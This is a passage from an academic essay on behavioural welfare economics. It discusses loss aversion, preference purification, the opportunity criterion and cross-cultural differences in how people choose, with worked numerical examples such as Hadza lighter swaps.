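It matters, too, whether people misjudge gains as well as losses. Suppose members of B expect winning 150 to feel like +150 and losing 100 to feel like −200, so that the gamble is worth

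½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25.

If the loss feels only half as bad as expected, the gamble is worth 75 − 50 = +25, and refusing it was an error. But if the win also feels only half as good as expected, the gamble is worth 37.5 − 50 = −12.5, and refusing it was right. People who overestimate all their future feelings by the same proportion still choose correctly between options, so a study that measures only losses can't show that loss-averse choices are mistaken.

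In 2010, McGraw, Kahneman and two colleagues described a further problem with measuring how losses and gains feel. People tend to rate a loss by comparing it with other losses and a gain by comparing it with other gains, so a rating of 5 for losing $50 and a rating of 5 for winning $50 may describe feelings of different strength. When the researchers asked people to compare the two on a common scale, losses had the greater effect. Some of the evidence that losses feel no worse than gains may therefore come from how researchers asked the question.

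Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that larger losses hurt more than gains please. In 2018, De Neve and colleagues compared people's reported well-being with the growth of their national economies, using surveys that covered more than 150 countries, 2.3 million people in the United States, and four decades in Europe. Well-being was more than twice as sensitive to a shrinking economy as to a growing one.

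Suppose one country's economy grows by 1 per cent a year for three years, while another's grows by 4 per cent, shrinks by 2 per cent and then grows by 1 per cent. Both end up about 3 per cent larger. If losses count twice as much as gains, so that each point of growth adds one unit of well-being and each point of decline removes two, the steady country gains 3 units and the unstable one gains 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Someone who turned down the unstable path because they expected it to feel worse would be right.

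The factor of two is similar to the average λ of about 2 that researchers find in gambles, but this may be a coincidence. A recession also brings unemployment, bankruptcies and fear, which lower the well-being of people whose own income has not changed. A better comparison uses changes in each person's own income. In 2013, Boyce and colleagues used surveys that followed German and British people over several years, and found that a fall in income affected well-being more than an equal rise. But people whose income falls have often lost a job or become ill, and researchers can only partly account for the effects of those events.

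These findings don't really contradict the laboratory results. A person may quickly get over losing $3 on a coin toss and still suffer for years from a lower income. If so, π should be fairly low for small one-off gambles and closer to 1 for lasting cuts in income. The evidence on incomes is more relevant for the official who wants to replace B's fixed benefit with one that pays 150 more or 100 less, and it supports taking the refusal seriously. Kermer's coin toss is more useful to an official deciding whether to warn people off a cheap lottery or cheap insurance against small losses.

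These predictions may also be more accurate in some cultures than in others. Lam and colleagues reported in 2005 that Euro-Canadians overestimated how happy pleasant events would make them, while East Asians did not. They attributed the difference to attention. Someone who thinks only about the coming event overlooks everything else that will affect their mood that day, and the East Asian participants seemed to consider more of it.

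The finding on pleasant events doesn't show whether the same is true of losses. If it is, an official would have more reason to discount the fears of Euro-Canadians than those of East Asians, which would reverse the usual pattern in which an outsider questions the choices of people outside the West. The finding also can't show how these errors affect choices overall, because overestimating the pleasure of winning draws people towards gambles, overestimating the pain of losing puts them off, and the net effect depends on which error is larger.

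### What a test in two cultures would need

The reflection experiments took place in Ohio, New York, Bonn and Osnabrück, and online with Americans. All the participants lived in two rich Western countries, and most were students. Comparing the Ohio and Bonn results doesn't show how American and German culture differ, because the experiments used different rules, gambles and ways of counting mistakes. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which people in two cultures reconsider the same loss-averse choices, or one that compares how accurately they predict the pain of losing money.

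A test of reflection would first have to ensure that both populations understand the explanation equally well. Even with a careful translation, people with more schooling will find a diagram of coloured circles easier to follow. Participants corrected 71 per cent of violations in Ohio but only 21 per cent online, even though both groups came from one country and shared a language. If a difference of that size appeared between Ohio and rural Ethiopia, many readers would attribute it to culture. Participants should explain the rule in their own words and apply it to a new example before researchers count their verdict. If many people fail, the researchers should change the explanation instead of dropping those people, since dropping them would leave a better-educated sample.

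Deference to the experimenter could also distort the comparison. People may change an answer because a visitor from a university seems to want them to, and this pressure is probably stronger where teachers and officials expect obedience. Even in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit the rule as to drop the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their gambles also responded faster (28 seconds) than those who dropped the rule (41 seconds). Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that this may reflect a stronger preference for the rule, but people deferring to the experimenter would also respond faster.

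Testing whether people also correct violations of the opposite rule gives a rough measure of how much they defer to the researcher. Suppose that people in A correct 50 per cent of their violations of a sensible rule and 10 per cent of their violations of its opposite, while people in B correct 70 and 40 per cent. The raw figures suggest that people in B care more about the sensible rule. Subtracting the figures for the opposite rule leaves 40 points in A and 30 in B, which suggests that people in B care less. Subtraction is crude, because a deferential person may also sincerely want the sensible rule, but without the figures for the opposite rule the researcher would not know that deference was a problem. Having local people run the sessions and letting participants answer in private would help to reduce deference, and including pairs of choices that already agree would help to detect it.

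Participants also need arguments on both sides, which should come from both populations. Economists can easily argue for accepting B's gamble: it gains 25 on average, and someone who takes many such gambles will almost certainly come out ahead. They are less likely to think of the reasons people in B might give for refusing, such as having to explain the loss to a parent or being the one poorer relatives rely on. Researchers could collect reasons in interviews, have people in each place judge which are strongest, and then show everyone the same selection in random order. Some reasons will apply in only one population. If people in B stand by their refusal because of obligations that people in A don't have, both populations' verdicts can be sound.

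A test of experience, unlike a test of reflection, has a selection problem. People who refuse gambles never find out how losing feels, and those who accept may be the ones who mind it least. Comparing how volunteers in A and B feel would therefore underestimate the pain of loss, and more so in B, where fewer people accept. Researchers would have to choose at random who faces the gamble, which would be ethical only if they gave people the money beforehand. Paying it as wages several weeks before the toss could make it feel more like the participants' own. Researchers should also ask participants how they feel both on the day and later, in case shame or hardship takes time to appear.

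People in different cultures also use rating scales differently, and some avoid the ends. Suppose people in two populations expect a loss to lower their mood by 6 points and it actually lowers it by 4, but members of one population report only 60 per cent of any change. They will report an expected drop of 3.6 points and an actual drop of 2.4. Their error will look smaller, at 1.2 points instead of 2, although both populations made the same error. The ratio of actual to expected change is two-thirds in both populations, so researchers should divide the change each person reports by the change that person predicted. This works only if people use the scale in the same way before and after the toss and don't shrink large changes more than small ones.

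Because of the problem McGraw and colleagues found, participants should also compare losses directly with gains, for example by saying how large a win would have felt as strong as the loss they just had. Their answer is an amount of money, which is easier to compare across languages than a rating on a happiness scale. If members of B who lost 100 say that only a win of 200 would have felt as strong, their λ of 2.0 was an accurate forecast. If they say 120, the gamble they refused would have suited them.

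The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same person. A member of B might lose 100, find that it hurt much less than expected, hear the arguments on both sides and still refuse the next gamble. Researchers would have to ask whether that person failed to learn from the experience or had a reason for refusing other than the expected pain.

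## Whether there is a true preference beneath the anomaly

Someone who has experienced a loss, heard the arguments on both sides and still refuses a gamble may be making an error. But an official who calls it an error needs some idea of what the person would choose without the error. Economists who practise preference purification try to work out what the person would have chosen with sound reasoning. Their method assumes that sound reasoning would have produced a definite preference.

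The Hadza of Tanzania make a good test case, since people in isolated camps swapped a randomly assigned item about half the time and people in camps exposed to tourists only a quarter of the time. Suppose that everyone finds lighter B more useful than lighter A by 2 units, and that giving up a lighter one already holds counts against a swap by up to 3 units. Swapping A for B is then worth

2 − 3a

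to the holder, where a is the weight that person gives to keeping what they have, from 0 to 1. Swapping B for A is worth −2 − 3a, so nobody does it.

Someone with a = 0 (the isolated owner) always ends up with B, and someone with a = 1 (the exposed owner) keeps whichever lighter they are given by chance. If everyone in the isolated camps has a = 0, and the exposed camps are evenly split between 0 and 1, the isolated camps will swap 50 per cent of the time and the exposed camps 25 per cent, close to the real figures. Other explanations also fit the data, but these invented values let us state the dispute precisely as whether an exposed owner who keeps A would be better off with B.

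### A rational agent inside a shell

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that purification depends on an implausible picture of the mind. In this picture, a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell. Inattention, poor memory and weak will belong to the shell and distort how the agent's preferences show up in behaviour. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

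Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a clear right answer. When energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, someone who picks a more expensive one has presumably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of taste. There is no similar way to rank an apple against a chocolate bar. In a 1998 field experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and more of them picked an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon instead of after lunch. The time of day when people choose gives them no reason to want a different snack a week later, so the choices look inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show which snack was right.

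Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. To test whether better reasoning would make him consistent, they then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Joe could therefore remain inconsistent even if his reasoning had no faults.

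Even if a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to choose one arbitrarily, and there is no reason to think that Joe held that ranking all along.

Psychology does not identify an inner agent with true preferences either. Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The reflective system may not be the inner agent, because it may have no complete set of preferences of its own. It evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic system with difficult problems.

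Some economists purify preferences statistically. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 that a doctor treating an unconscious patient could use the patient's earlier answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. If the answers are inconsistent, the doctor fits prospect theory to them, resets loss aversion and probability distortion to neutral values, and follows the corrected preferences. Infante and colleagues object that the patient only chose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, since someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 per cent chance will give that figure if asked.

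The same procedure would set a to 0 for the exposed owner and conclude that this person truly prefers B. But the exposed owner knows which lighter is more useful and which one they hold, so they have no false belief to correct. A critic could equally say that isolated people would care about their possessions if their neighbours stopped demanding them, so their true a is 1. Purification assumes that one camp's choices are distorted but gives no independent way to tell which camp's.

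Infante and colleagues would allow an economist to set *a* to 0 for convenience, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment similarly has to assign a single home to someone with two addresses, but doesn't claim to have discovered where that person really lives. Infante and colleagues object that behavioural economists present regularisation as the correction of errors.

### Coherence without an inner agent

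Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden took the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied in 2016 that there is no inner rational agent and that purification doesn't need one. Hausman describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each binge. We can be fairly sure from her own concerns, knowledge and regret that she would not binge if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that this defence still relies implicitly on an inner agent.

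In 2023 the philosopher Lukas Beck tried to resolve the dispute by separating two meanings of "rational". A preference can be rational because the person reached it by good reasoning, or because it fits with the person's other attitudes. Only the first meaning requires a hidden process that produces good preferences. Beck uses the second, and defines purified preferences as those of an imagined version of the person whose attitudes all fit together but otherwise differ as little as possible from the person's real attitudes.

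In Hausman's example, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is hers, but she intends to take the cake. Replacing that last intention with one to take the fruit makes her attitudes coherent. Beck treats this purified preference as evidence of what is good for her and does not claim that her welfare consists in satisfying it, so it need not matter that she never had that preference.

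Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise argues that economists can require preferences to be informed and consistent, though not perfectly so, without saying what mental process formed them. One reason Fumagalli gives for these requirements is that satisfying consistent preferences tends to serve people better. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, might pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with the original item and less money.

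That argument does not work against the exposed owner because, as Infante and colleagues note, nobody can exploit a person who refuses every swap, even though no fixed ranking of the goods explains what that person keeps. The exposed owner may end up with a less useful lighter, but whether that is a loss depends on how much keeping it matters.

Beck acknowledges a further difficulty with this method. The woman could also become coherent by giving up her intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Beck would break the tie with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is generally good for people. Suppose the exposed owner wants the more useful lighter, knows that it is B, and still intends to keep A. Dropping either the wish or the intention would restore coherence. Shared beliefs don't help much here, because useful things and treasured possessions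 can both be good for people.

The exposed owner may also never have cared most about having the more useful lighter. In that case the owner's attitudes are coherent, and Beck's method leaves the preference unchanged. The isolated owner's attitudes may be coherent too. On this account, each camp can have its own true valuation, and the difference between them is not evidence against either.

### Several acceptable ways to choose

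Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, poses a dilemma for anyone who believes in complete hidden preferences. If these preferences are real states of mind, people act against their own better judgement in every anomaly, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may be poor evidence of what people want now. For example, someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but that doesn't justify taking a book from someone who knows less.

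Thoma avoids the dilemma by starting from more basic desires, such as those for health or good taste, which people combine into a preference when they have to choose. These desires are often vague, and there may be no single correct way to combine them. In Thoma's example, a person takes skimmed or full-fat milk depending on the coffee machine's default setting or a recent reminder about health, but might consistently choose either over cream. Each choice of milk can reflect an acceptable balance between taste and health, so inconsistency alone is not evidence of a mistake. An economist can say that both milks are better than cream for this person and that neither milk is better than the other.

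This offers a way to justify Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation without assuming an inner agent. The relation ranks options only where a person's choices agree. In those cases, every acceptable balance of the person's desires seems to favour the same option, whereas conflicting choices probably mean that the desires are too imprecise to rank the options.

Suppose any value of a from 0 to 1 is an acceptable balance for the exposed owner. Swapping A for B is then worth between −1 and +2, and the sign changes at a = 2/3, so there is no fact about which lighter is better for this person. Swapping A for a third lighter that is 4 units more useful would be worth 4 − 3a, which is at least +1 at every acceptable balance. If the exposed owner refused that swap too, an official would have some reason to look for a false belief, such as a fear that the new lighter is broken. For an isolated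 owner who always takes B, B is better, so the two camps again get different answers without either being mistaken.

The approach treats conflicting choices as all acceptable until someone finds evidence of a mistake. That is a reasonable burden of proof, although some people who switch between options are merely careless. Thoma also questions overriding choices even when the evidence of a mistake is clear. Economists who defer to people about their ends, even when people may be wrong about what is good for them, need to explain why they should not also defer about means.

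### Values that conflict

In a 2026 article, Lecouteux and the economist Ivan Mitrouchev argue that economists disagree about inconsistent choices because they hold different values, often without stating them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare what a person chooses in each context with what is better for that person in that context. A context is a set of influences on the choice that the theorist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. For the exposed owner, the context is which lighter the experimenters happened to hand over.

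| Value | What it requires | Verdict on the exposed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better only if the person chooses it in some context, and must be better if they choose it in every context | None, because the person keeps A in one context and B in the other |
| Normative context-independence | The same option is better in every context | Either A or B is better throughout |
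| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, the option the person chooses is better | A is better for someone holding A, and B for someone holding B |

Cᵧ denotes the person's choices in context γ, and ≻ᵧ denotes what is better for the person there. Consumer sovereignty requires ≻ᵧ = Cᵧ in every context, and context-independence requires ≻ᵧ to be the same in every context. If Cᵧ changes with the context, these requirements cannot both hold. The isolated owner chooses B whichever lighter they receive, so B is better for that person under all three values. Standard welfare economics assumed that everyone chose this way, so economists never had to decide which value to keep.

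An economist must therefore either call one of the exposed owner's two choices an error or give up on a single measure of the owner's welfare. Combining the choices by some formula doesn't easily avoid this problem. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that if we treat a person as a group of selves, one for each context, combining the selves' preferences resembles combining those of different voters, and well-known proofs show that no method of doing that satisfies every reasonable condition.

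They keep normative individualism but consider consumer sovereignty too strong, because people can be unaware of what influences them. A voter may favour a candidate whose team has artificially boosted the candidate's visibility on social media. The voter doesn't know that visibility has had any effect and would not think it a reason to vote for anyone. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev therefore propose a weaker value, consumer autonomy, under which

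Cᵧ = ≻ᵧ only if the person knows of every irrelevant influence on the choice.

An economist can treat a choice as a person's own only if the person knows what influenced it and accepts that influence. Knowledge alone is not enough, because people with an addiction may know exactly what drives them and wish that it didn't.

Under this rule, an official would tell the exposed owner that many people in the exposed camps keep whichever item chance gives them, and ask whether that changes anything, rather than try to calculate what the owner really wants. An owner who replies that the lighter is theirs and that this is reason enough has made an autonomous choice. If the owner is surprised and asks for B, that is a reason to discount the earlier refusal. Isolated owners should get a similar explanation, since the custom of sharing may influence them in ways they haven't noticed.

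The weak point is the word "irrelevant". Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist decides which influences count as irrelevant, and the dispute is over whether holding a lighter is a reason to keep it. They propose that people compare how the same choice looks to them from different contexts. Someone who has lived in both kinds of camp could do this fairly well.

### Judgements hidden in the method

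Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that nobody can infer welfare from behaviour without deciding what people ought to care about. Kolmar identifies five things that behaviour leaves open: how to divide the world into options, what people's preferences are about, what rule people follow when they choose, the "social technology", and how satisfying a preference affects experience. A sixth problem is that people may face options they have never experienced.

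Several of these gaps matter for the lighters. If "the lighter I was given" and "the other lighter" count as different options, the exposed owner has been consistent. If the exposed owner follows a rule of never trading with strangers, keeping A shows nothing about how much they value either lighter. And if isolated people have never worked for wages, their past choices can't show whether paid work would suit them.

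Kolmar concludes that no version of the method can be both definite enough to rank options and neutral about what people should value. On this view, economists who think they are only respecting preferences are relying on undefended claims that certain things are good for people whatever those people think, which Kolmar calls hidden objectivism.

The argument against neutrality is persuasive, because even Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule depends on someone deciding which features of a choice to ignore. But the charge of objectivism does not seem to fit every case. An economist who asks the exposed owner whether holding the lighter matters, and uses the answer, has made a value judgement about whose opinion should count, but has not claimed that attachment or usefulness is good for everyone.

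### When contact changes the preference

Suppose now that the two owners are the same woman, with a = 0 while her camp is isolated and a = 1 after several years of dealing with tourists. Swapping A for B was worth +2 to her before and is worth −1 now. An official making a decision about lighters can use her present valuation. Deciding whether to bring the tourists is harder, because that decision determines which valuation she will have. She may think it petty to care about possessions before contact, but afterwards be glad to have things of her own and dread going back.

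Purification helps only if contact gave her a false belief or removed one. Her new reluctance may rest on better information than her old willingness if tourists sometimes cheat and she has learned to be careful, but it may rest on worse information if she now believes that every stranger cheats. Beck's method gives different answers before and after contact, because the nearest coherent version of a person changes when the person does. Beck acknowledges this and concludes that economists should be careful about basing policies on purified preferences.

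On Thoma's account, much depends on what contact changed about the woman. If she has the same desires as before and now balances them in a different but acceptable way, neither valuation is a correction of the other. If she has gained a desire for private property that she didn't have before, the standard for judging her welfare has changed, and Thoma's argument does not settle which standard should guide the decision to bring the tourists.

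The same problem arises with policies large enough to change what people want. Economists including Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that it undermines cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, where the effects last for generations. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) is an attempt to keep preferences central to judging such policies. One cautious approach would be to rely on what people value both before and after the change. If the woman wants medicine for her children both before and after contact, easier access to a clinic counts in favour of contact even if her feelings about lighters change.

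### Judging the options instead

Sugden proposes judging her position by the options she has instead of asking which lighter is better for her. Under his opportunity criterion, a person's position improves when they gain options and keep all the ones they had. Because the criterion compares sets of options, it requires neither a true preference nor stable tastes. Sugden addresses it to the citizens who have to live under an institution, instead of to a planner who looks after them. Citizens who know that their choices vary with the context may still want the freedom to make them, and Sugden treats people as responsible for their past, present and future choices, even those they now wish were different.

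Letting someone who holds A swap it for B expands their options from {A} to {A, B}, which is an improvement in both camps and at every value of a. Forcibly replacing A with B is not, because it changes their options from {A} to {B}. Similarly, making the riskier benefit voluntary in population B would add an option, while abolishing the fixed benefit would remove one.

If people in an isolated camp can trade with tourists and also go on living as before, the criterion ranks contact higher, even if contact changes what they want. But the old life depends on what the neighbours do. If others begin to keep what they earn, a hunter who comes home with nothing may no longer be able to count on a share of their food. The hunter would then have gained the option of selling bows but lost a form of insurance. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion cannot rank them.

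Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that the opportunity approach leaves no room for error. It offers little to a person who wants to stop taking a drug and can't, and it has trouble distinguishing a baker who puts the best cakes in the window from a shop that pumps in scents to change its customers' moods. Thoma adds that the case against hidden preferences doesn't force economists to give up ranking options, because it doesn't rule out a ranking based only on consistent choices.

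The criterion is most useful when an official can add an option without taking any away. An official who can afford only one kind of lighter for a whole camp has to compare {A} with {B}, which still requires some view about what the people there value.

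## Whose standard of rationality is applied

An official who can afford only one kind of lighter for a Hadza camp, or only one kind of benefit for population B, must judge what the people there value. If the official comes from population A, that judgment may reflect A's habits more than anything about B. Critics of behavioural research have argued that a similar bias affects whom researchers study, what they count as good reasoning, and their assumption that people choose what they like. Other critics worry that an official anxious not to impose A's views will leave people in B with false beliefs that cost them money.

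### The people researchers studied

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists had drawn conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, cite a count of the samples in leading American psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. The United States supplied 68 per cent, other English-speaking countries 14 per cent and the rest of Europe 13 per cent. About 5 per cent came from everywhere else, including Asia, Africa and Latin America.

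Henrich and colleagues also argued that WEIRD people are often unusual. For example, when one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, Americans give away 47 per cent on average and the Hadza give away 26 per cent.

American students are an unusual population, which is a good reason to doubt any figure for "human" loss aversion that rests on a few of them, such as the well-known estimate of 2.25 from 25 graduate students in California. It is a weaker reason to doubt a judgement that some choice is an error, because an unusual population can still be right. Foragers who are not fooled by the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, are right about the lengths of the lines.

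Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that more varied samples would solve only part of the problem, because psychologists' theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD too. In many experiments, as in a school test, a researcher sets a problem and the participant solves it. The 30-country study of loss aversion gave students everywhere the same kind of list of gambles. Students who have sat many exams will probably take an odd question about coin tosses at face value, but someone with less schooling may wonder why a stranger is giving money away. If that person refuses the gambles out of suspicion, the estimate of λ will reflect that suspicion as well as any loss aversion.

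Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs point to research in which people are observed solving problems they have chosen themselves. For loss aversion, that could mean recording which loans people take or which crops they plant. Those choices also depend on whether people can borrow and whether relatives would help them, influences that laboratory gambles are meant to exclude. An estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ would be more believable if both methods gave similar values than if it came from either method alone.

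### Different ways of reasoning

Suppose people in culture A judge a gamble by multiplying each payoff by its probability, while people in culture B ask an older relative what happened to others who took similar risks. In *Cognitive pluralism*, Stich separates three possible claims about such a case.

Descriptive pluralism is the view that people in different cultures reason in significantly different ways. Researchers can test this by observing how people in each culture reach their answers.

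Normative pluralism says that quite different ways of reasoning can be equally good. This does not follow from the descriptive claim that people reason in different ways. For example, someone might judge the odds by asking older relatives, but this is a poor method if the relatives remember the winners and forget the losers.

Evaluative-concept pluralism is the view that cultures have different concepts for judging reasoning. Culture B's closest word to "rational" might mean something like "safe for those who depend on you". Refusing the gamble could then be rational in B's sense and irrational in culture A's, even if everyone agreed on the gamble's effects. This difference in vocabulary would not show that accepting and refusing are equally wise.

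Stich notes that most people readily accept that one language is as good as another, but few accept the same about ways of reasoning. It is hard to say what makes one way of reasoning better than another. Many philosophers have tried to find out by examining their own intuitions about what counts as rational or justified. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, object that there seem to be normal, flourishing people whose intuitions differ. They ask why a philosopher's intuitions should count for more than those of another group.

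Their best-known finding failed to replicate in later studies. In the story they used, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has long owned a Buick. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most Western students said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, while most East Asian students said that he knows it. In 2017, Machery and colleagues reported that most people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States deny that someone in Bob's position has knowledge.

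Whose intuitions should count still matters for loss aversion, but it does not undermine every standard equally. A member of B who refuses two opposite gambles on the same coin toss gives up a guaranteed 50. If that person wants the money, they have a reason to change their method, whatever B's word for "rational" means. But having a λ of 2.0 does not by itself force anyone to give up a guaranteed gain. An economist who says losses should weigh no more than gains therefore relies much more on intuition, and has more to explain if people in B don't share it.

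### How deep the differences go

In *Is There a Geography of Thought?*, Engel (2007) doubts that East Asians and Westerners differ as deeply as the psychologist Richard Nisbett has claimed. In one experiment Nisbett cites, people read about one or both of two studies. One implied that older prisoners should stay in prison during an overcrowding crisis, and the other implied that they should be released first. Chinese participants who read about both found them equally plausible. Americans who read about both rated the more plausible study higher than Americans who read about it alone. Nisbett's team considered both reactions dubious, because contrary evidence is a poor reason to trust either study more.

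Engel replies that the Chinese participants could not have looked for a compromise without noticing the conflict. They may have had a different policy for handling contradictions, but that does not show they believed contradictory things.

Engel adds that Westerners often depart from logical rules too. From "If Paul goes fishing, he will have a good dinner" and "Paul goes fishing", it follows that Paul will have a good dinner. People stop drawing this conclusion when they also read "If Paul catches a fish, he will have a good dinner", although the extra sentence does not affect the logic. Researchers find this in every kind of population.

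In the 2010 mug experiment, the endowment effect (the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices) was larger among European Americans than among Asian Americans. An economist who treated every such gap as an error would therefore find more fault with European Americans. Consistency may be a Western ideal, but it does not describe how Westerners choose, so applying it everywhere would not simply mean judging others by Western behaviour.

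Engel also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that rules of reasoning hold only within a culture. If people realise that their rules are merely local, the rules lose their authority, but if they don't, it makes little sense to say that they follow local rules at all.

This argument seems hasty, because a rule can be local and still give people a good reason to follow it. Drivers in Britain have an excellent reason to keep left, even though they know it is a local custom. Avoiding losses may be a sound rule in B, where nobody helps a person who loses money, and an unnecessary one in A. Engel's dilemma is more persuasive against someone who thinks a plain contradiction is acceptable in some countries, since it is hard to think of a local circumstance that would make one acceptable.

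In *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, Lukes (2000) considers how to criticise another culture's beliefs fairly by examining a dispute between two anthropologists about whether Hawaiians took Captain James Cook for their god Lono during his visits in 1778 and 1779. Gananath Obeyesekere argued that the Hawaiians were too practical to mistake a British sailor for a god. Marshall Sahlins replied that this argument substituted European common sense for theirs. In Hawaiian belief, gods came from beyond the horizon and could take human form, and Cook arrived during Lono's festival and sailed around the island in the same direction as Lono's procession.

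Lukes prefers Sahlins's method of finding out how a strange belief fits with the rest of a people's life before translating it into something familiar, but rejects Sahlins's conclusion that different cultures have different rationalities. Outsiders could not identify a people's beliefs unless that people shared some basic criteria of truth and logic. Other criteria, such as what counts as an adequate reason for acting, can depend on context. Members of every culture also try to understand, predict and control the world, so it is always fair to ask how well they succeed.

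On Lukes's account, an official may ask whether people in B are right about a coin, an insurer or a helpful uncle, after learning why they hold those beliefs. The argument gives much less support to correcting their loss aversion (λ), because someone who minds a loss twice as much as a gain does not thereby hold a false belief about the world.

### Whether people choose what they like

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, tested whether this works equally well in two countries. In one experiment, students in northern California and Mumbai rated five black gel pens on six questions and then picked one to keep. Of the 49 North Americans, 84 per cent picked the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62 per cent of the 60 Indians. In an earlier experiment with pictures of everyday items,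 the figures were 73 and 63 per cent of choices.

The Indian students knew what they liked. They rated items about as quickly as the North Americans and distinguished between the pens somewhat more sharply. However, they took about half a second longer to choose between items. To check whether Indians felt they did not deserve the most expensive pen, Savani and colleagues asked another 102 Indian students to estimate each pen's price. The estimates did not predict which pen a student took.

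Having a choice also seemed to matter less to the Indians. In another experiment, the experimenter either let students choose a pen or chose one for them. North Americans liked the pen more if they had chosen it, but Indians liked it equally either way. All these students lived in or near big cities and chose among cheap goods, so the results may not apply to villagers or to larger decisions.

An economist could reply that the Indian students chose what they preferred, and that liking a pen is only one reason to prefer it. Someone may like the slim pen best but take the sturdy one because it will last. Savani and colleagues mention other research in which practicality predicted Indians' choices better than it predicted North Americans'. The 38 per cent of Indians who passed over the pen they liked best may therefore not have made a mistake.

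Even so, the result creates a problem for measuring welfare. A psychologist who relies on ratings and an economist who relies on choices would disagree about which pen is best for 16% of North Americans and 38% of Indians. The choice of measure therefore matters fairly little in California but affects many more people in Mumbai, where an official needs to ask them why they left the pen they liked. A student who wanted a sturdier pen has given a reason to trust the choice. A student who felt that a good person should not take the nicest thing has also given a reason, but the official may want to know whether the student agrees with that rule or merely fears breaking it.

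The surroundings can also change the result. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (2017) describes a similar experiment with 42 students in New York and 51 in Japan. After each choice, participants said whether it had been easy or difficult, and half of them saw a simple smiling or frowning face beside these answers. Higher scores meant that choices followed ratings more closely. Without the faces, the Americans scored 2.94 and the Japanese 2.71. With the faces, the Americans scored 2.88 and the Japanese 2.89. The samples were small, and 18 of the 42 Americans were of Asian descent, which may have narrowed the gap. But if a drawing of a face can remove a difference between two countries, that difference is a poor guide to what either population would choose in other settings.

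Social cues affect choices differently in Japan and India, so dividing the world into an individualist West and a collectivist East would mislead an official. *When norms loom larger than the self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015) found that both Americans and Indians expected others to disapprove of people who choose mainly by their own preferences. Drawing attention to such norms made Indians' choices follow their ratings less closely but had no effect on Americans' choices. The two populations seem to recognise a similar norm but differ in how far they act on it.

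### When a mother chooses

Most research suggests that people do better when they choose for themselves. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that having a choice increased people's interest in a task, their effort and their performance. The effect on interest was stronger among children than adults.

*To increase engagement, offer less* summarises an experiment from Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999) in which children aged seven to nine worked on a puzzle. European American children were more motivated when they had chosen the puzzle themselves, whereas Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mother had chosen it. Iyengar and Lepper found the same pattern for choices made by trusted peers. An official who equated welfare with making one's own choices would have to conclude that the Asian American children were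 worse off with the puzzle that motivated them most.

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, studied the question in Hong Kong and reached a more qualified answer. They asked 56 children attending after-school courses how much they enjoyed the course, who had chosen it and how close they felt to their mother. Among children who felt less close to their mother, those who had chosen the course themselves were more motivated. Among the rest, who had chosen made no detectable difference. Mothers in close relationships may have known what their children would like, so Bao and Lam ran a second study in which a researcher decided whether the child or the mother would appear to choose a word puzzle. Choice again mattered less to children who felt close to their mother. However, only two school classes took part, one for each condition, and the classes may have differed in other ways.

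Bao and Lam distinguish making a choice from autonomy, which means endorsing what one does. A child can wholeheartedly accept a course her mother picked if she trusts her mother, and may not feel free when choosing among options she dislikes. In their fourth study, of 99 children, greater autonomy was associated with greater motivation regardless of how close the children felt to their teacher.

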